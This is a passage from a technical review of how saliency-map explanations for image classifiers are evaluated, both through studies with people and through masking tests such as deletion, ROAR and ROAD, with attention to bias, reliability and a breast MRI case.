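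Müller sorted 68 studies by where the task directs people's attention: to the classifier in 37, to the image in 27, and to both in four. The distinction can be thin, since Müller counts deciding whether a masked picture matches a word as a task about the image, but deciding whether to accept a classifier's label as a task about the classifier, although people do nearly the same thing in both.

Müller argues that the more important question is whether knowing where to look is enough to do the task. If it isn't, as with the husky's fur, an experiment will probably show no difference between a good map and a bad one.

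### Comparison groups and other controls

The most important control is a group that does the same task without maps. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why, although the explanations in the study were not saliency maps. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People without any help were right 46% of the time. Those who saw a simulated AI's recommendation were right 68% of the time, and those who saw both the recommendation and an explanation were right 74% of the time. Without the group that saw only the recommendation, readers could easily credit the explanations with the whole improvement of 28 points, even though 22 of those points came with the recommendation alone.

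In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies compared maps with a baseline without them. Some others compared them with random guessing, which is a much weaker test. In one study, the classes had labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were the only clue to the answer. Participants did better than chance, which shows that the maps contained some information, but not that they would help anyone who could read the real labels.

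People might look more carefully at any image with a heat map on it, whatever the map shows. Researchers can test for this by using an uninformative map as a placebo. It can be a map of random regions, a deliberately distorted map, or one that marks whatever stands out in the photograph without using the classifier. Müller notes that in a few studies people with maps outperformed the classifier working alone, but similar gains also appeared with uninformative maps or with no maps.

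Testing each condition on a separate group prevents what people learn in one condition from affecting the next, but it requires more participants because differences between people no longer cancel out. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) divided 90 people into three groups of 30. One group saw Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, another as contour lines, and the third as masks that show only the regions above a cut-off. On each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map and selected those that captured the object well. For a photograph of a polar bear, one participant in the heat-map group accepted six versions, while one in the mask group accepted three.

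The underlying map was the same, so the way it was drawn changed people's judgement of it. If an experiment compares one method's heat maps with another method's masks, researchers therefore can't attribute the result to the methods. Zhao and colleagues also found that people judge a map less harshly when it extends beyond the object than when it covers too little of it. This could favour methods that produce broad blobs, at least when people judge maps by how well they fit the object.

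Attention checks remove people who click without reading, a common problem in online studies. Buçinca and colleagues asked questions such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 participants in one experiment and 11 of 113 in another. Zhao and colleagues were stricter, requiring people to judge four clear-cut maps correctly before they could take part. A question about the sky doesn't show whether a participant looked at the maps. But excluding everyone who ignored the maps would be a mistake, because real users may ignore them too.

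### Better judgement or readier agreement

When people check a classifier's answers, their accuracy can change because they have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones or because they have become more willing to agree with the classifier. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each answer gives a person some evidence that it is correct, and that the person accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers tend to give more evidence than wrong ones, but the two distributions of evidence overlap.

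Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and $FA$ the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions. A lower $c$ means the person agrees more readily.

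In a hypothetical experiment, people without maps accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With maps, they accept 90% and 58%.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 | 1.28 − 0.20 = 1.08 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.29 | −0.74 |
| Team accuracy if the classifier is right 70% of the time | 74.0% | 75.6% |
| Team accuracy if the classifier is right 50% of the time | 70.0% | 66.0% |

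Sensitivity stays at about 1.1, so the maps haven't helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but have only made them more willing to agree with the classifier. Yet with a classifier that is right 70% of the time, people's accuracy rises from $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6=0.740$ to $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.42=0.756$. A researcher who reported only this increase could wrongly conclude that the maps work. With a classifier that is right half the time, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Accuracy stays the same if the classifier is right about 64% of the time. An experiment should therefore report separately how often people accept correct and wrong answers, since overall accuracy depends on the mix of images the researcher chose.

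Something similar happened in a real experiment, though with word puzzles rather than images. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The criterion was 0.19 lower among people who received AI recommendations, and 0.34 lower among those who also received explanations, than among people who had no AI help. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The parallel isn't exact, because the criterion measures readiness to say that the theme was present, not readiness to agree with the AI. Each person also made only 20 judgements.

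Agreeing with an AI more often can sometimes help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin lesions and judgements of hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and follow advice too rarely. A map that only made these people agree with the AI more often would probably raise their accuracy. However, Müller's review lists increased agreement with wrong answers among the known effects of saliency maps.

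### Do people reward persuasion?

Herman (2017) objects in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that testing with people favours explanations that persuade. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit what its users know, expect or prefer. People more readily understand and trust explanations that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, testing with people can favour an explanation that is wrong in the same way.

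Herman expects the field to adapt gradually to human biases as researchers publish the methods that do best with people and others imitate them, even though nobody intends this. Training an attribution method on deletion and insertion scores creates a similar problem, because methods will come to exploit the weaknesses of any test.

Herman's objection is very strong against ratings, because people may rate a map highly simply because it persuades them. It is weaker against tasks with right answers. A map that persuades people to accept a classifier's mistakes should lower their accuracy, and a map drawn to match their expectations should mislead them when they have to predict an unexpected answer. But persuasion lowers overall accuracy only if the experiment includes enough mistakes. In the invented example, the classifier was right 70% of the time, and persuasion alone raised accuracy by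 1.6 points. The objection therefore still applies to studies that report only overall accuracy when most of the classifier's answers are correct.

Herman wants to keep tests with people and proposes two remedies. One is to build an explanation in two stages. Researchers would first make the most faithful explanation they can and check it by computation, then simplify it for its readers and test the simplified version with people. Herman's example is a decision tree that researchers cut from 40 levels to ten. For saliency maps, the equivalent would be to use tests of faithfulness to choose the attribution method, then experiments with people to decide how to draw the map.

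The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the objective that produces the explanation, for instance by adding the term

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\big)^2$$

The sum grows as the explanation's predictions move further from what the user expects, and the weight $C_{\text{user}}$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the user trusts their own judgement. Researchers could then see how much the explanation had changed to suit the user. Herman admits that collecting what users know is expensive and that any trait left out of the objective would remain a hidden bias. The two-stage approach looks far more practical.

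### Ratings, proxy tasks and real decisions

Even among tests with people, an easy test can give the opposite result from a realistic one. Buçinca and colleagues ran their food study in two forms. In the proxy task, 183 participants learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, different participants made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations along with the AI's recommendations. Each explanation was either four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

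| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the ingredient lists in the real task and the other explanation in the proxy task. Yet in the real task, the ingredient lists left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Accuracy in the proxy task did not reveal this difference, because participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

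They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and follow the recommendation. Eleven other participants thought aloud while doing the real task, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely.

This evidence counts heavily against ratings but less clearly against forward simulation. Müller points out that predicting a classifier can be informative for developers and safety evaluators, who need to know how it will behave. Prediction is close to their actual task, whereas for a doctor with a patient it is a proxy. Buçinca and colleagues discovered the problem by running a better experiment with people, so their results support using realistic tasks rather than leaving people out.

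Recent papers still use ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 2026 study with 65 graduate students, participants compared plain gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, and one combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Average trust in the classification was 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.08 and 3.14 for the other two, and 58% of participants found the smoothed version's maps the easiest to understand.

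But the ordinary classifiers were right on about 90% of normal test images, compared with about 80% for the other versions. The students therefore put more trust in the versions that were less accurate on such images, though the adversarially trained versions did resist attacks much better. The maps' ratings also improved far more than their faithfulness. On the clothing images, one of the study's two collections, a masking test gave 0.22 for the ordinary version, 0.21 for the adversarially trained one and 0.23 for the smoothed one. Students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgment about plausibility.

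### Cost and repeatability

Money is often less of an obstacle to studies with people than *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) suggests. Biessmann and Refiano designed their experiment to last about ten minutes and paid $11 an hour, or less than $120 for all 62 participants. Zhao and colleagues paid 90 people $10 each. The 2024 paper also objects that studies with people take time and that results vary with who takes part.

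The small number of images is a more serious limit. Biessmann and Refiano used ten faces, and Buçinca and colleagues used 24 meals, while masking tests run on thousands of photographs. With so few images, one method may do best only because of the particular pictures used. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight classifiers by computation. Doing the same with people would require testing 104 combinations, each with enough participants and images to give a reliable result.

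Poor design also makes results harder to repeat. Only 53% of the studies in Müller's review reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Better training in experimental methods would help with these problems, but not with the shortage of suitable participants. In an example from *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, people who know little about dogs may give a high score to a map for a bullmastiff that highlights features common to all dogs, and miss that it ignores what is distinctive about the breed. The same problem arises with medical scans, where the people who can do the task are scarce and expensive. Six of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed had experts in the subject of the images as participants.

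## Whether masking shows what the classifier used

A masking test needs no radiologists, but it measures faithfulness only if confidence falls because the mask removed evidence the classifier was using. Confidence could also fall because the mask damaged the picture. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs was never trained to classify images with parts blacked out. Researchers call this problem distribution shift, because the masked images come from a different distribution than the training images.

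Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be. Their ResNet50 correctly classified 76.7% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the evidence was still in the pictures, but the original network could no longer use it.

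Researchers mostly use masking tests to compare maps, and damage to the image can distort the comparison because removing thousands of scattered dots damages an image differently from removing one blob. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that both the information in the removed pixels and the isolation of pixels contribute to the fall in confidence. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made confidence fall fastest at first, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness, but then the fall stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, tiny changes that fool a classifier, like the one that made a classifier label the panda a hat.

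### The choice of fill value

No fill value is neutral, and changing it can change which method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the plain gradient, and KernelSHAP, which resembles LIME, on handwritten digits. When random noise replaced the masked pixels, the plain gradient had the best deletion score (lower is better) at 20.2, against 23.9 for KernelSHAP and 25.2 for LRP. With blur, LRP scored best at 19.3, and the plain gradient scored 23.0.

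They then asked how far a researcher could steer the result by choosing among settings that are all common in the literature. They allowed three fills, three numbers of pixels removed per step, and maps with or without normalisation. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods could be made to win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
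| Plain gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Lower scores are better, but they can only be compared within a row, because the number of steps changes the size of the area. The differences between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, as the test used only 500 images. LRP's drop from first place to a distant last is much less likely to be chance. On ImageNet photographs, however, the plain gradient won under all three choices of settings, so how much someone could manipulate the ranking by choosing the settings depends on the images.

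Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. This makes cherry-picking harder, but someone still has to choose which settings to include, and the average gives bad settings the same weight as good ones.

The fill can also favour particular methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that a masking test has to make the same design choices as an attribution method that works by masking. If an occlusion map and the test both fill masked regions with grey, the test checks the map against nearly the same measurements that produced it, including any unusual effect of grey on the classifier's output.

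Integrated Gradients has a similar advantage when its baseline matches the fill. With a black baseline, it gives a score of zero to the black gaps that distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8. A deletion test with a black fill leaves those gaps unchanged, so they appear not to matter, even though filling them with white would turn the 3 into an 8.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much each design choice matters. They hid more and more random patches of photographs and averaged the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Changing what filled the patches typically moved this average by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. The classifier's effect came partly from its training. Two classifiers with the same ResNet50 architecture reacted very differently to patches of a single colour, because one had been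 trained with a more elaborate procedure and had learned to ignore blank areas.

They also show how the fill interacts with the order of removal. One of their fills takes pixels from a random training photograph, and another uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to generate plausible content.

| Fill | Pixels removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph | most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | plain gradient |
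| Training photograph | least important | LRP | plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | most important | LRP | plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last. Removing the least important pixels first is the same as running insertion backwards, provided the fill is the same. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine this order with removing the most important pixels first. Their score is the area between the two curves, which cancels much of the fill's general effect on confidence. It ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of fill, patches and classifier. This consistency is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right, and the combined score can hide that a map is good at finding necessary pixels but bad at finding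 sufficient ones.

Filling the masked region with more realistic content may reduce distribution shift, and *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model in this way for microscope images of tissue. But the generator may restore the evidence that the mask removed. If the mask covers a dog's face, the generator will probably fill in a dog's face, and the classifier's confidence will stay high even if it relied on the face. The generator can also add something that belongs to another class, which lowers confidence even if the classifier didn't rely on the masked region.

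### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues kept the crude fill and changed the classifier instead. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and make further versions with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over.
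4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

The new networks were trained on damaged images, so unfamiliarity with the damage should no longer cause errors. On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

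ROAR doesn't test the classifier that the maps explain, so its results don't show that the common methods are no better than guessing. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover cases where accuracy stays high. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to use the animals instead and still be accurate. A map that correctly marked the snow then gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

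The same problem appears in the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. They generated data points with 16 values each:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only the first four values depend on $z$. The "worst possible" ranking puts the other twelve first. Removing values in this order without retraining made a linear model lose accuracy quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until all twelve were gone.

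They take this as a success for ROAR. But the noise $\eta$ is present in all 16 values and is usually much larger than the signal. A fitted model can use the twelve values to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did rely on the twelve values, and the test without retraining correctly detected the effect of removing them. ROAR identified the values a model needs to learn the task, which are not the same as the values this model used.

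A map can also score well on ROAR because of the shape of what it removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two rankings that did not depend on the classifier or the bird. One removed random pixels and the other a random rectangle of the same area. With half of each image removed, the retrained networks classified 71% of images correctly when random pixels were removed and 28% when a rectangle was. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered missing pixels can be inferred from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects.

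Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses no knowledge of the classifier, so by a theorem of information theory it can't add information about the classifier to a map. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This doesn't prove that the blurred maps are less faithful, because blurring can average out noise and so produce a better ranking from the same information, but that explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle.

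### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining creates a further problem because the new network can learn from where the missing pixels are, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, but once those pixels are removed, a retrained network can still tell which side the object was on from where pixels are missing. Its accuracy doesn't drop, so the good map gets a poor score.

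To see how much this matters with real images, they trained a network only on the masks, black-and-white pictures showing which pixels an attribution method had selected. The images came from CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

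Rong and colleagues separate this leak from what the test is meant to measure. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, and let $I$ stand for the information that two things share. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the evidence in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure, and the second is the class information in the mask. The third term can cancel the second only if the filled image doesn't reveal the mask. Filling with a constant colour does reveal it, since a small network could pick out the filled pixels almost without error.

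Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore uses a fill that is hard to spot. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving those directly beside it twice the weight of the diagonal ones:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising the pattern. Rong and colleagues then checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods similarly. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

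| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows give the more useful result. If retraining barely changes the ranking, researchers can skip it and test the same classifier that the maps explain. Skipping it also cuts the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

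ROAD still has weaknesses. Results from the two orders of removal often disagree, with a correlation of about 0.6, although Rong and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement is legitimate, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Filling a large gap from its edges produces a smooth smear, which few photographs contain. ROAD also still gives better scores to maps that highlight solid regions. When Song and colleagues blurred the maps, ROAD scores improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

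### Testing the tests

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they measure something like anxiety, because nobody has the true value to compare with. They start by checking whether a test is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. A test has to be reliable before it can be trusted, though it can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to masking tests. They treated each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and asked how well the judges agreed. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

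$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. For four attribution methods, with AOPC measured over 100 removed pixels, the values were:

| Test | Average colour as fill | Random colours as fill |
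|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of changing single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding an edge detector to the comparison raised the highest value to 0.48, still well short of 0.65. A worse problem was that the edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all, had one of the two best scores when the least important pixels were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it ranks large areas of flat colour lowest, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the classifier could use.

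The two orders of removal even tended to give conflicting results for individual maps. For SHAP, a relative of KernelSHAP, the two AOPC scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are, so SHAP mostly did badly by one test on the images where it did well by the other. The classifier probably loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed.

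Averages can still be useful when alphas are low. Over 10,000 images the average scores were very precise, so a test can establish that one method beats another on average under a given fill. Some of the disagreement may also be genuine, if different methods suit different images. But a doctor with a single scan can't infer from a method's good average that the map of that scan is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues also studied just one small network, and they present the results as a warning rather than a general verdict.

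Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher reliability for a test that hides nothing. They arranged four photographs in a square mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of a map's importance fell on those two. Alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across seven versions of the measure for a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, and from 0.52 to 0.67 for a smaller network, VGG11. These figures don't show that masking tests are reliable, and the mosaic test depends on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class.

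One of their results shows that methods can be ranked reliably whether or not their maps are right. They made mosaics from two breeds of mountain dog and expected the maps to do no better than chance, because the breeds look so alike. Alpha for precision, the share of positive importance on the right photographs, was only 0.24, but alpha for sensitivity was 0.98. Sensitivity compares the positive and negative importance that a map gives to the right photographs, so a method that hardly ever gives negative scores will do well on every image. The ranking was almost perfectly consistent because each method's tendency to give positive or negative scores was consistent across images.

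Checking validity requires cases where the researcher already knows what the classifier used. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build some, but had to use models so simple that the results didn't carry over to larger ones. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generate artificial birds from separate parts, so they can remove a whole part and record the classifier's response without cutting a hole in the picture. This avoids most of the problems with fill values, but only for classifiers of artificial birds.

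### A case from breast MRI

These problems also affect medical images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, tested maps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It removed patches in four ways. Three replaced them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked them inside the transformer, so the rest of the computation never received them. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and three of the saliency methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients.

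| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black masking, the best method beats a random order of removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. The black used in this test was far darker than anything in the scans, and all the scores with it are close to one third, which is what guessing among three classes would give. Black masking apparently reduced the classifier's performance to chance level before the order of removal could matter.

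The ranking of the top two methods changes with the fill, which the study emphasizes, but the gap between them never exceeds 0.010 and their confidence intervals always overlap. The fill has a much larger effect on whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. Attention masking looks like the best option here, although it works only for transformers, and even a transformer may behave oddly when patches are missing if its training never included missing patches.

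The class that a map explains mattered nearly as much as the fill. Grad-CAM makes a map for each class, but some attention-based methods, including last-layer attention, make one map for all classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.336, better than last-layer attention's 0.407. When the study averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its score worsened to 0.475, not far from random. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its class-specific maps. The averaging also changed how Grad-CAM treats negative gradients, so the worse score may overstate this advantage.

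When only the first 30% of removals are counted, Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, 0.110 to 0.117. The study also lists patch size and the class whose confidence is recorded as likely influences, but it didn't vary either one. The choice of class could matter a great deal here because the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. For the other 43%, the predicted class and the true class differ, so a map that explains one could be scored on the other.

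### What a careful test should report

A deletion score on its own now says very little. To interpret one, a reader needs at least the following:

- **The fill, and results for more than one.** At least one fill should differ from any that the compared methods use internally.
- **Both orders of removal, shown separately.** A combined score is useful only alongside them.
- **The patch size, the number of steps and the share of the image removed.** The area under the curve can depend on all three.
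- **The class each map explains and the class whose confidence is recorded.** These should be the same, and methods that can't single out a class need a separate comparison.
- **Scores for a random order and an edge detector.** If a method can't beat them, the test offers no evidence that its maps are faithful. The random order should remove regions of similar shape to the method's own, since scattered pixels and solid blocks do such different damage.
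- **The spread across images as well as the average.** Tomsett and colleagues found that earlier work had reported only averages.
- **How smooth the maps are.** Song and colleagues recommend this for ROAR, where smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in scores between methods.

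## When people and the classifier see the same masked images

Even a carefully reported masking test measures only how the classifier responds. To find out whether the maps that work best for the classifier also work best for people, researchers can have both identify what the same masked images show. This is the most direct comparison because both get the same task and the same images. But the result still depends on which classifier and images the researchers use.

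### Angry and happy faces

Biessmann and Refiano had 62 crowd workers and EmoPy, an open-source classifier, label partly masked faces as angry or happy. They chose expressions because saliency maps for ordinary photographs often just locate the object, and they didn't want to reward a method for that. They made maps for EmoPy with guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient, then revealed the top-ranked pixels in ten steps, from 5% to 60% of the image.

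People did best with guided backpropagation, next best with relevance propagation and worst with the gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. At lower levels of visibility, nearly twice as many people were willing to name an expression with guided backpropagation as with the gradient. Once more than 45% of the pixels were visible, people recognised the expression reliably with every method. Accuracy at the lowest levels was about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two expressions, so "I don't know" apparently counted as a wrong answer.

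The classifier was most accurate with about 30% of the pixels visible, even more accurate than on whole faces, and its accuracy fell irregularly as more pixels disappeared. No method was consistently best, and the gradient, which was worst for people, sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano also ranked the three methods for each face, using the share of correct answers for people and the cross-entropy loss for the classifier. This loss is low when the classifier gives the true expression a high probability. At most levels, the methods did not differ significantly in the classifier's ranking, though guided backpropagation may have had an advantage at 19% and 26%.

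They concluded that measures computed without people are unstable and don't represent what people find useful. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) put the conclusion more strongly in a shorter account of the same experiment, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans Are Not Correlated*. Despite its title, the paper compares average ranks and gives no correlation coefficient.

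The 2019 account also examines the faces that the classifier got wrong. With 6% to 19% of the pixels visible, people tended to give the classifier's wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to repeat a model's mistakes. But participants never saw the classifier's answers, so only the visible pixels could mislead them. And because there were only two expressions to choose from, anyone who named the wrong expression for these faces agreed with the classifier. People also said "I don't know" less often with guided backpropagation, which could by itself produce more right answers and more wrong ones. Separating the two explanations would require the error rate among the people who named an expression. The 2021 account omits the analysis of misclassified faces.

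### A classifier with little to lose

The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the classifier could hardly do the task even with nothing hidden. Biessmann and Refiano call its performance competitive with the state of the art, but their table of results for the 114 unmasked faces implies roughly these counts:

| | Classifier answers "angry" | Classifier answers "happy" |
|---|---|---|
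| 45 angry faces | 21 | 24 |
| 69 happy faces | 23 | 46 |

The classifier was right on 67 of the 114 faces, or 58.8%. A program that always answered "happy" would be right on 69, or 60.5%. (Biessmann and Refiano don't report these counts or this comparison, which are calculated from the table.) A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the counts don't establish that the classifier could tell the two expressions apart.

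A masking test ranks maps by how well they preserve or destroy the classifier's performance. People's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 100%, which left plenty of room for a better map to show an advantage. The classifier's performance started close to what it would get by always giving the same answer, so a good map had almost nothing to preserve. If three maps do equally well under these conditions, they may be equally faithful, or the test may be too insensitive to show a difference. The breast MRI study had the same problem when black patches reduced its classifier to chance level.

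Scoring the classifier against the true expression makes the problem worse, because it can give a faithful map a bad score. Suppose the classifier mistakes an angry face for a happy one because the teeth are visible. A faithful map would rank the teeth first, and the classifier, shown only the teeth, would confidently answer "happy". The loss for the true answer would then be high, and the map would score badly. This could happen on any of the roughly 41% of faces that the classifier got wrong. The usual deletion and insertion scores avoid this by tracking the classifier's original answer. A map could still reveal why a classifier gives the answers it does, even if they are often wrong.

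The experiment also used only ten source images, so one changed answer moves the classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match people's ranking one time in six.

Biessmann and Refiano chose the mask levels using pilot tests of how many pixels people needed, so differences between the methods had the best chance of showing up in people's answers. They didn't adjust the levels to the classifier in the same way.

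Guided backpropagation, the method that did best with people, fails sanity checks. Nie and colleagues showed that it partly redraws the photograph, so people may have recognised a sketch of the face. The human ranking is probably accurate about which pixels best show an expression, but it is poor evidence about which map best explains the classifier. The experiment found a clear ranking for people but no usable ranking for the classifier, which is a weaker result than two conflicting rankings.

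### A guessing game with 3,200 workers

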